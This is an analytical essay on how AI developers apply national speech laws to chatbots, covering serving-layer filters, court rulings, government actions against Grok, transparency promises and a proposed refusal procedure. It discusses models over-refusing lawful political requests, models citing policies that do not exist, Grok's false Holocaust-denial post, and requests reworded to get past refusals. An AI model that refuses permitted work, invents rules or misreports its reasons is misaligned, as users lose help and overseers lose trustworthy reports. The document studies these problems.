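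No large developer says it follows the strictest law, but some models behave a little as if their developers did. The Oversight Board sent requests from Australia and found that models refused more often when the requests concerned repressive governments. It calls these extra refusals a possible form of "censorship-by-proxy", because Thai or Saudi restrictions then limit people whom those laws do not cover.

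### Training and the serving layer

One of the two places a developer can put a national rule is the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training changes. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so a rule trained into them applies in every country. If a developer trains a model not to mock the Thai king, it will also refuse to help a student in Brisbane write a flyer that mocks him.

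The serving layer can treat the two cities differently. A typical system would work like this:

1. The service estimates the user's country from the internet address, the account details or both.
2. It selects the instructions and filters for that country.
3. The model drafts an answer under those instructions.
4. A filter checks the draft, and the service sends it, blocks it or adds a notice.

A company can delete a filter on the day a court strikes down the law behind it. Retraining a model takes longer, and its effects are harder to confine to one country. The models are cautious about Taiwan even though Taiwan protects political criticism, which suggests that they may apply habits learned from one country in another.

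In early 2025, when people asked DeepSeek's R1 model about politically sensitive Chinese subjects in the company's app, they saw answers appear and then vanish because a filter removed them. People who downloaded R1 and ran it themselves avoided the filter, but the model still refused many of the same questions because of its training.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, therefore keep their trained refusals wherever they are used, but not the developer's filters. Whoever downloads one can retrain it, as the American search company Perplexity did with R1 in February 2025, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 subjects that it believed the Chinese authorities censored. Few newspapers or campaign groups could afford to do this, so most people who download a model will use it with the refusals its developer trained into it.

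**Business customers** make a user's location harder to judge. Suppose a Kenyan newspaper builds a writing tool on an American model and runs it from a data centre in Ireland. The developer sees an Irish address and can't tell that the user is in Nairobi unless the newspaper says so. The newspaper may not know about the developer's filters. The Oversight Board argues that developers share responsibility for harm done through their customers' products, and should help those customers understand when government pressure affects an answer.

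**Travellers** make it less clear what "local" means. A German on holiday in Bangkok has a German account and a Thai internet address. Going by the address fits better with how criminal law usually works, since visitors have to obey the law of the place they are in. It also lets a Thai exile in Berlin get help with the flyer, which she couldn't get if the company went by nationality.

A location rule doesn't protect users from prosecution, though. Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, posted links to a translation of a banned biography of Thailand's king while living in Colorado. Thai authorities arrested him when he visited the country in 2011, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. A model could reasonably mention that risk to a user who says she is planning a trip, and still write the flyer.

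### What courts told Yahoo, Google and Facebook

Courts have argued about the reach of national speech law since the early years of the web. In 2000 two French anti-racist groups sued Yahoo because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its visitors were. The Paris judge asked three experts, who estimated that internet addresses would identify about 70 per cent of French users, and that asking visitors to declare their nationality would raise this to around 90 per cent. He ordered Yahoo to block French visitors' access to the memorabilia within three months or pay 100,000 francs a day.

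Yahoo argued in an American court that the First Amendment made the order unenforceable in the United States. A district judge agreed, but in 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed the case without deciding that question. By then Yahoo had already banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide. The French court had asked only for a block in France, so American collectors lost access because of Yahoo's choice. A company can end up applying one country's law everywhere simply because a single rule is easier to run.

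The EU's highest court considered the same problem twice in 2019. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 because it removed certain links about people only from its European sites. In *Google v. CNIL*, the court ruled that EU law did not require worldwide removal. Google had to remove the links from its sites for EU countries and take steps that prevented, or at least seriously discouraged, people in the EU from finding them on its other sites. But the court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against the right to information.

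Nine days later the same court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*. A Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then leader of Austria's Greens in parliament, a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". The judges held that EU law did not stop an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to remove the post, and others with an equivalent meaning, worldwide, as long as the order respected international law.

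The Google ruling is the better guide for models. A politician can use the Facebook ruling to have an insult removed in countries where voters may lawfully repeat it, and other governments can ask for the same power. If Austria may control what Canadians read about an Austrian politician, it is hard to explain why Thailand may not control what they read about its king.

Neither ruling applies neatly to a chatbot, because both concerned material that was already online at a known address. A court can list the posts to block, but a model writes new text each time. The EU judges recognized part of this problem in the Facebook case, where they said that an order against equivalent posts must be specific enough that the company doesn't have to assess each one independently. An order forbidding a model to "insult the president" would fail that test, because the company would have to decide whether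 a joke about his economic policy was an insult.

Social media companies also developed ways to limit the damage from local laws. In 2012 Twitter began withholding posts only in the country that objected to them. It first did this to a neo-Nazi group in Germany, whose posts remained visible elsewhere. Google began publishing figures on government removal requests in 2010, and Meta and X now publish their own. Outsiders can use these figures to see which governments request the most removals, though they have to trust the companies to report honestly and learn little about informal pressure. Chatbot users get even less information about most refusals.

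### What governments have done about chatbots

In July 2025 Grok posted crude insults on X about Turkey's President Erdoğan and the republic's founder, Atatürk. A court in Ankara ordered particular posts blocked, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Turks could still use the chatbot, although many headlines described a ban on Grok.

Turkish courts have continued to block Grok's posts. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) reports a count, going back to February 2025, by the monitoring platform Expression Interrupted. The blocked posts included allegations about officials, politicians and public institutions, some of them claims of favouritism. A false allegation could justify a libel suit, but it's hard to see how a claim of favouritism threatens national security.

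Turkey could use its usual methods because Grok had published its answers on a social network. A private answer has no public address to block, so a government that objected to one would have to demand a change to the model or its filters, or cut off the whole service.

In November 2025, Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a common claim among Holocaust deniers. Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X, and in February 2026 investigators searched the company's Paris offices. Prosecutors could act because Holocaust denial is illegal in France, but xAI had good reason to correct the answer in every country because it was false.

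The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. That case was mainly about sexualised images of real people, so it offers little guidance on political speech.

The United States has used its buying power to influence how models handle politics. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers of those models may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025.

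The order governs government purchases and doesn't forbid companies to sell partisan models to the public. A user who asks for a one-sided speech can still get one. But people disagree about what counts as "neutral", and a developer that wants government contracts has a reason to adopt the administration's view. If it does so through training, the change will also affect users in Nairobi and Berlin. The Federal Trade Commission's July 2026 proposal on secretly slanted models would apply beyond government purchases because it concerns what companies tell consumers.

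The most relevant African disputes involve social networks. In June 2021 Twitter deleted a post in which Nigeria's President Muhammadu Buhari, recalling the country's civil war, warned separatists that he would treat them "in the language they understand". His government suspended Twitter two days later and kept it blocked for seven months. The government lifted the suspension after announcing that Twitter had agreed to register in Nigeria and pay tax there. West Africa's regional court ruled the suspension unlawful only after it had ended.

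The son of a murdered Ethiopian professor is suing Meta in Kenya over Facebook posts that he says led to his father's death in 2021. Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case, although Meta is American and the murder took place in Ethiopia. A developer therefore can't assume that only courts in its home country or in the country where the harm occurs will judge what its model wrote.

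### Local law or a human rights baseline?

Applying the law of each user's country respects the different ways countries have weighed speech against other interests. It also gives the company a simple answer when officials complain. The argument from respect is strong where voters can change the law, but much weaker in Thailand, because people there risk prison for criticising the king, whom the law protects. Following local law would also mean giving the least help with political criticism to the users who need it most.

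Under a human rights baseline, the company would apply the Covenant's test for restrictions on speech to each such law. Germany's ban on Holocaust denial would probably pass, since the UN Human Rights Committee upheld a French conviction for the same offence. Thailand's law against insulting the king would fail, as would Turkey's law against insulting the president, which the European Court of Human Rights found incompatible with free expression in 2021.

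The obvious objection is that a company would be judging laws passed by national parliaments. It might also judge them unfairly, accepting a European law as reasonable while treating a similar African one as repressive. If a developer applies Britain's Public Order Act to users in London, it needs evidence about how Kenya enforces its very similar law before it treats users in Nairobi differently.

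However, a company that followed local law would still have to use judgement to interpret vague offences and to decide whether an order came from a proper court or just from a minister. The Covenant at least gives it a public standard that most of these governments have accepted. The baseline with narrow exceptions is therefore the best of the four options, provided the company keeps the exceptions in the serving layer. Training should include only rules that the developer would defend in every country.

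Under this option, the model will refuse some requests that are legal in the user's own country. For example, it may refuse to write a leaflet denying the Holocaust for an American, even though he could lawfully write and publish one himself.

### Telling users what the law removed

OpenAI has made the most specific promise about local restrictions. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains how the company would adapt ChatGPT to different countries, starting with a version for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. Anything left out for legal reasons "will be transparently indicated to the user in each model response". The notice must state what type of information was removed and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI will also identify anything it adds.

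Suppose a user in Turkey asks for a biography of a minister, and a court has ordered OpenAI to leave out a corruption allegation. The notice might read, "This answer omits an allegation about the minister's finances because of a Turkish court order." The user would then know roughly what is missing and could look for it elsewhere.

The promise of a notice in every response comes from the February post. The Model Spec's red-line principles contain only a more general commitment. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI committed to "further transparency" when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws, especially if this could affect people's fundamental rights. Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in the version of 29 October 2026.

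The two texts also differ on how far the law can change an answer. According to the post, localisation can affect tone or language but not the substance or balance of the facts. The Spec says that localisation should never override its more important rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Leaving a corruption allegation out of a biography changes the balance of the facts, even when a notice makes the omission honest.

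Another change in the October 2026 Spec makes the choice of country more important. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws" when it explains what its fixed root rules are for. He thinks this is a bad change. The phrase doesn't specify which country's law applies when the user, the company and the person criticised are in different countries. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, adds that the company's rules are no substitute for legal requirements, so a user can't assume a draft is lawful just because the model wrote it.

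The promise has other gaps:

- **Business products:** The Spec's transparency commitments cover ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow them but doesn't require it, so the Kenyan newspaper's readers might never see a notice.
- **Informal pressure:** A minister's phone call is not a legal requirement. If OpenAI gave in to one, the February post would not clearly oblige it to tell anyone.
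- **Trained refusals:** A filter can produce a reliable notice because the company knows which rule triggered it. If a model has picked up a habit of avoiding the Thai king, no program knows that a notice is due.

The model's own explanation can't fill the last gap, because models sometimes cite policies that don't exist. A separate program that applies the legal rule should write the notice instead.

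The Oversight Board's recommendations cover more ground. It wants AI companies to:

- disclose government requests that affect a model's answers, from training through to release and afterwards, and explain how they responded
- publish a policy on government demands that conflict with human rights law
- tell users when a law, a company policy, a formal request or informal pressure affected an answer, and name the country
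- look for restrictive laws that their models have learned by accident, report what they find and correct it
- inform business and government customers through standard documents such as model cards.

Naming informal pressure is the most valuable addition, because officials often prefer a quiet request to an order that somebody can challenge in court. This addition is also the hardest to enforce, since the company may be the only witness to the request. The recommendation about accidental learning matters too, because notices don't cover refusals that a model learned in training.

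The Board asks companies to have a policy on unjust government demands but lets them decide its content. It points to the Global Network Initiative, through which technology companies and rights groups have worked out guidelines on when to resist such demands. The guidelines can help a company insist on a written order or interpret the order narrowly, but a government can still press its demand.

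### When disobeying would cost a whole country its access

In August 2026 a Turkish court ordered X to block an account belonging to the presidential campaign of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul. Reuters' *X says Turkish court ordered block of Istanbul Mayor Imamoglu’s candidacy account* (2026) reports that the account had about 225,700 followers and that the court cited national security and public order. X blocked the account inside Turkey, published the order and challenged it in court.

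Under a human rights baseline, this is roughly what a company should do when it can't simply refuse. People outside Turkey could still read the account, and people inside knew who had removed it. But a candidate lost his audience at home while the case went on, which is what the government wanted.

The orders have also multiplied. Bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026) counts nearly 5,000 blocked accounts between September and November 2026. They belonged to journalists and LGBTI+ groups, among others, and some had posted about a climate summit or an investment fund crisis. Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026) reports that 21 organisations, including Human Rights Watch, urged platforms in October to resist the orders. A company can defend complying with one narrow order as a condition of staying in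 the country, but a company that complies with thousands is helping to run a system of censorship, even if it has appealed against every one.

Refusing a government's demands can also leave people without the service. Turkish law lets the authorities slow a disobedient platform until it is almost unusable. Before the 2023 election, Twitter restricted some posts in Turkey, and Elon Musk said the alternative was to have the whole service throttled. In 2017, Wikipedia refused to remove passages linking the Turkish state to militant groups in Syria. Turkey blocked the entire encyclopaedia for almost three years, until its Constitutional Court ruled that the ban violated free expression.

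Wikipedia's victory in Turkey is encouraging, but it depended on a court willing to rule against the government. While the site was blocked, Turkish readers also lost its articles on medicine and mathematics. Losing a chatbot could do more harm, because people use one for work, schoolwork and translation as well as politics. Some would switch to a competitor that refuses more requests and gives less explanation when it does.

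It is therefore often better for a developer to obey a narrow law than to withdraw its model from the country. If Turkey forbade chatbots to write insults about the president, a developer could block such requests inside Turkey, tell users why, and continue helping them write leaflets about inflation. It should contest the law in court and keep the restriction out of the model's training, so that it doesn't affect Turks in Berlin.

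Some demands are different in kind. A government might forbid the model to tell users that an answer has been censored, so that they take it for a complete one. It might require the model to state a falsehood, for example that a jailed candidate had withdrawn. It might also demand the names of people who had asked for flyers against the president, which the company could supply because it stores their conversations. Handing over critics' names so that they can be jailed could easily count as contributing to the gross abuses that the UN Guiding Principles warn companies about.

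In those cases the company should refuse and accept that it may lose access to the country. Users are worse off with a model that secretly lies to them, or reports them to the police, than if they had never had it, whereas users who lose a model know it is gone and can look for another.

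## How could a developer write and test the rule?

A refusal rule is easier to defend if two people applying it to the same request usually reach the same answer. OpenAI similarly says one reader of its Model Spec should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly inside or outside the rules. "Be careful with political content" fails that standard because one reader would refuse to write a harsh campaign speech and another would write it.

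The following procedure is one option. It is stricter than US law on calls for violence and more lenient than many European laws on policy arguments, and it deals with deception separately. A developer could reasonably weigh these concerns differently.

### Five questions

1. **What does the text urge people to do?** The model won't urge violence or another serious crime in the real world, whatever the date. It helps with calls to vote, strike, boycott or hold a sit-in, and can mention the penalty if a sit-in would break the law. Arguing that an act is justified doesn't count as urging it.
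2. **Whom does the text attack?** Officials and parties have to put up with insults. If the text attacks people for a protected characteristic, the model leaves out dehumanising language and accusations against the whole group but keeps the policy argument. It also leaves out unsupported accusations of crime against private people whom readers could identify.
3. **What has the user revealed about intent and timing?** The model refuses if the user reveals a plan to hurt people, even if the text looks harmless. If an angry crowd has already gathered, it also refuses texts that it would otherwise only soften. An unpopular opinion is not evidence of a plan, and users don't have to explain themselves.
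4. **Does the text deceive readers about its source or the facts?** The model won't forge another person's message or give false voting instructions. It leaves out claims that the user admits inventing or that the evidence clearly refutes. Exaggeration, opinion and obvious parody can stay.
5. **Does local law require a narrower answer?** A separate program in the serving layer checks this for the user's country. It applies laws that meet the UN Covenant's test, and applies others only if the company can't reasonably avoid them. It tells the user what the law removed.

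Each question gets a score *q* of 0 for full help, 1 for help with changes or 2 for refusal. The strictest score decides:

outcome = max(q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄, q₅)

A score of 1 means the model can remove the problem and still do what the user wanted. For example, the model leaves one violent line out of a long speech, but refuses a speech meant to start a riot. It tells the user what it left out or why it refused.

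Requests for fiction or teaching material require some judgement. For example, the model can write a villain's speech if the surrounding scene makes the speech hard to reuse at a real rally.

### Eight requests

The legal columns show whether each system would allow a penalty or court order if the user published the text. They leave out defamation. The South African column includes civil orders under the Equality Act.

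| Request | US | Europe | South Africa | Rabat | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh stump speech | No | No | No | No | Full help |
| Call for a crowd to storm a counting centre tonight | Yes, if intended and likely to work | Yes | Yes | Not covered | Refuse |
| Essay defending revolt against a dictator | No | Rarely | Rarely | Not covered | Full help |
| Leaflet against an ethnic group | Generally no | Often | Often | If intent and likely harm are clear | Help with changes |
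| Flyer against a king protected by insult law | No | In some countries, though Strasbourg has objected to such laws | No | Not covered | Full help, unless a local block applies |
| Article denying a genocide | No | Depends on the country and the genocide | If it promotes hatred and harm | Only if it incites | Refuse |
| Forged voting notice | Under election law | Under election law | Under election law | Not covered | Refuse |
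| Letter exploiting a named voter's fears | No | Rarely | No | Not covered | Help with changes |

The stump speech can call the mayor a disgrace and ignore everything he did well. The model would have to change it only if the candidate wanted to include something like an invented bribe.

The model refuses to write the call to storm the counting centre because of the first question, so it would still refuse if the user changed "tonight" to "next month". US law might protect the later version. The model can offer to write a call for a peaceful protest outside or a formal demand for a recount.

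The model helps fully with the essay on revolt because the essay defends an act without telling anyone to carry it out. If the user asked for an ending that tells readers to kill a named ruler, the model would leave that out.

The leaflet could argue for lower immigration or against a new hostel, but it couldn't call the group vermin or criminals. If the user wants only the insults, the model can't remove them and still help him, so it refuses.

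The result for the flyer depends on where the user is, even within the European Union. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) quotes the Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content, which includes anything that breaks EU law or any member state's law that is compatible with EU law. A developer therefore needs a separate answer for each country and can't load a single European list into a filter.

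The model should decline to write the article denying a genocide because its claims are false, but it can explain what deniers claim and why historians reject it. The model can also help a user argue accurately that killings he accepts took place don't meet the legal definition of genocide. Under this rule, it could have helped Doğu Perinçek make his case, but not a Holocaust denier.

Unlike the forged notice, the letter has an honest version with the same purpose. Suppose a volunteer wants to frighten a named neighbour into voting for his candidate, and says she is terrified of burglars. The model can write to her about the candidate's policing plans, but it won't invent a wave of burglaries. OpenAI's 2025 rules would not have allowed the model to tailor the letter to her at all.

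### Can models apply legal definitions?

Research on German law suggests that models do this poorly, especially without a detailed procedure. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025), in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, asked four open-weight models whether each of 150 invented posts broke section 130(1) of the Criminal Code, the ban on inciting hatred. On a scale of agreement with legal experts, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the experts scored 0.79 and no model scored above 0.41.

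The model Command R+ scored 0.32 when the researchers named the correct section and 0.41 when they asked about section 1000, which does not exist. Its answers probably depended on how offensive the posts were rather than on the law in the question. They also contradicted each other in 60 per cent of cases, for example by classifying the same post as both protected speech and a crime.

The models recognised some parts of the offence much better than others. Their best score was 0.68 for calls for violence, but only 0.05 for incitement to hatred. This supports a procedure that relies most on whether the text urges violence. The models were small and are now old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

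Dividing the law into smaller questions can help. von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, had models answer separate yes-or-no questions about section 130(1), which ordinary software then combined. In simplified form, a post is punishable if

(H or V) and P and G

where *H* means that it incites hatred, *V* that it calls for violent or arbitrary measures, *P* that it is suited to disturbing the public peace, and *G* that it targets a protected group. With the three best models, 80 to 86 per cent of the posts they flagged were illegal according to the reference labels, and they caught 82 to 89 per cent of the illegal posts. When the same models decided in one step, only 34 to 49 per cent of their flags were correct.

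Giving a model the full definitions in one long prompt did not reliably help, so the improvement seems to come from having it answer each question separately. The one-step models often flagged Holocaust denial, which a different subsection covers. Von Cossel suggests that models confuse offensive speech with illegal speech because they were trained on far more judgements about what is offensive than about what is illegal.

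His results warrant some caution. Most of the labels came from laypeople, and the sample an expert checked contained only nine illegal posts. One model, GPT-5 mini, missed all nine. A single wrong "no" on a required element is also enough to clear an illegal post. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, so he has an interest in the method's success.

Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, found a similar benefit for German insult and defamation law. Their score gives equal weight to criminal and lawful posts, and a perfect result is 1. GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 when it received only the names of the offences, and 0.716 when it worked through six steps with examples. A simple program that copied the label of the most similarly worded post scored 0.644.

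Even the best versions of the four open-weight models missed between 26 and 57 per cent of criminal posts and wrongly flagged many lawful ones. Gnadt and colleagues conclude that such systems can sort posts for human review but shouldn't decide alone. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) found the opposite, that models tended not to call a post prosecutable, so a developer can't assume that every model will be too strict.

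These studies tested posts that people might publish, while a developer has to judge requests for text that doesn't exist yet. They also give little reason to expect a model to apply Kenyan or South African law well. Local lawyers should therefore write the rules for the fifth question, rather than leaving the model to work them out from memory.

### What mistakes would cost

As with guesses about intent, even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1,000,000 people make political requests and 1,000 of those requests are for incitement. A filter catches 95 per cent of the inciting requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others:

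- 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 inciting requests stopped
- 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980 legitimate requests blocked

The share of refusals that are correct is

950 / (950 + 19,980) ≈ 0.045

or less than 5 per cent. The filter also misses 50 inciting requests. For half of its refusals to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand.

The filter blocks about 21 legitimate requests for every inciting one it stops, so it is worth using only if stopping one inciting text matters more than refusing 21 legitimate requests. That is easy to accept for calls to burn down a hostel but much harder for rude leaflets, particularly since the user can still write one himself. This is a good reason for the model to offer help with a changed version in doubtful cases, because an unnecessary edit harms a leaflet's author less than an unnecessary refusal.

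The problem does not show up in a test with equal numbers of harmful and legitimate requests. Anthropic's election test has 300 of each. On that test, the same imaginary filter would stop 285 harmful requests and block 6 legitimate ones, so 98 per cent of its refusals would be correct.

A perfect score on 300 legitimate requests is also less reassuring than it sounds. A model that wrongly refused 1 per cent of such requests would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300:

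0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, it would refuse almost 10,000 legitimate requests in the imaginary million. A developer needs to test thousands of ordinary political requests to measure an error rate this low.

A second, more careful check can reduce wrong refusals. Von Cossel suggests using a quick model to find possible violations and a structured procedure to examine them before an expert reviews the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the structured check keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and removes 95 per cent of the mistaken ones. That leaves 855 correct refusals and 999 wrong ones, so about 46 per cent are correct, but another 95 inciting requests get through. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the structured check may misjudge some of the same requests as the quick model.

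### Testing the rule

**Paired requests** can show whether a model treats similar people differently. Liu and colleagues did this with countries. A developer could do the same with the eight requests, for example by swapping the parties in the stump speech, the kings on the flyer or the ethnic groups in the leaflet.

The model should treat a call to storm a real counting centre differently from one in a novel. If it refuses both, it is reacting to the words rather than following the procedure. Reviewers should also rate the quality of both parties' speeches with the party names hidden.

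A developer needs to test the rule in **several languages** because models don't behave the same way in all of them. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models endorsed limits on rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

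Refusing too little is also a risk. *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (2025) tested models in Ethiopian languages and found that all of them would produce hate speech with minimal resistance. A developer who tested the leaflet request only in English would learn little about how the model responds in Amharic.

The instructions themselves can cause refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) told small models that they worked for a supreme court. On a test designed to detect over-refusal, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for prompts about violence from 15 to 40 per cent in French and from 13 to 54 per cent in German. Qwen 3 hardly changed. A developer should therefore compare refusals with and without the procedure, in case its legal vocabulary makes the model more cautious than the rule requires.

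**Local lawyers' labels** would test the fifth question. At least two lawyers from each country should independently judge whether publishing a text would be unlawful there and record which elements of the offence it meets. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022) showed that laypeople can label posts consistently when they answer a series of simpler questions. Lawyers are still necessary because laypeople can agree on the wrong label.

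The lawyers should not decide whether the model ought to refuse. For example, a Thai lawyer may correctly label the flyer illegal in Bangkok, but the procedure still requires the model to write it for a student in Brisbane.

Disagreements between models can show where the rule is unclear. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents that settled difficult cases. Disagreement between models fell by a factor of up to 57. They also labelled the user's intent separately from the harmfulness of the text, much as the procedure does.

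*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that violations of the written rules were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where twelve models strongly disagreed. A rule on ethnic hatred should settle how to treat a slur in a friendly sentence. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral moderation tool treated such sentences as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

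Agreement is still not proof that a rule is good. Several models could follow a detailed ban on criticising kings perfectly.

**Rephrasing refused requests** tests whether the refusals have any practical effect. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models were not the hardest to get around. If a model complies once a request is reworded, a strict rule still turns away honest users but does little to prevent misuse.

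The developer should publish most of the test requests, so critics can see how hard they are, and keep the rest secret, so nobody can train a model to pass them. Anthropic is working with The Future of Free Speech and two other organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

### What critics would say

American free speech advocates would object that the model refuses calls for crime that the Brandenburg test protects. They would also distrust the second question, because a company's staff would decide which accusations lack support. This is a serious worry if the staff share the same politics. Testing the model with the political parties swapped would catch some political bias, but not bias in how the company chose its evidence.

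Supporters of European hate speech laws would probably object to the model helping users revise their texts. The model may make a leaflet against refugees more respectable and more persuasive by removing its insults. Jeremy Waldron would allow moderate arguments against immigration, but the judges in *Féret* let Belgium punish a party leader partly for his party's policy proposals. Under the procedure, the model would help argue for many of those proposals.

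Someone familiar with South African or Kenyan cases might object that the questions miss context. A model could overlook a coded word such as *madoadoa*, or refuse a protest song because it doesn't know the song's history. Supporters of the Rabat test could add that the procedure ignores the speaker's status, so the model would write the same speech for a mayor and a teenager. The developer usually can't verify who is asking, but the objection is strong when a user's account clearly belongs to a politician.

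Both governments and their critics would object to the fifth question. Thailand would complain that people abroad can still get the flyer, and critics of its insult law would complain that a user in Bangkok might be unable to get it.

A developer that finds five questions too many could have its model refuse only calls for violence, forgeries and false voting instructions. That rule would be easier to explain and would rely on the kind of incitement that models recognise best. But the developer would have to accept that the model would write the leaflet calling an ethnic group vermin.
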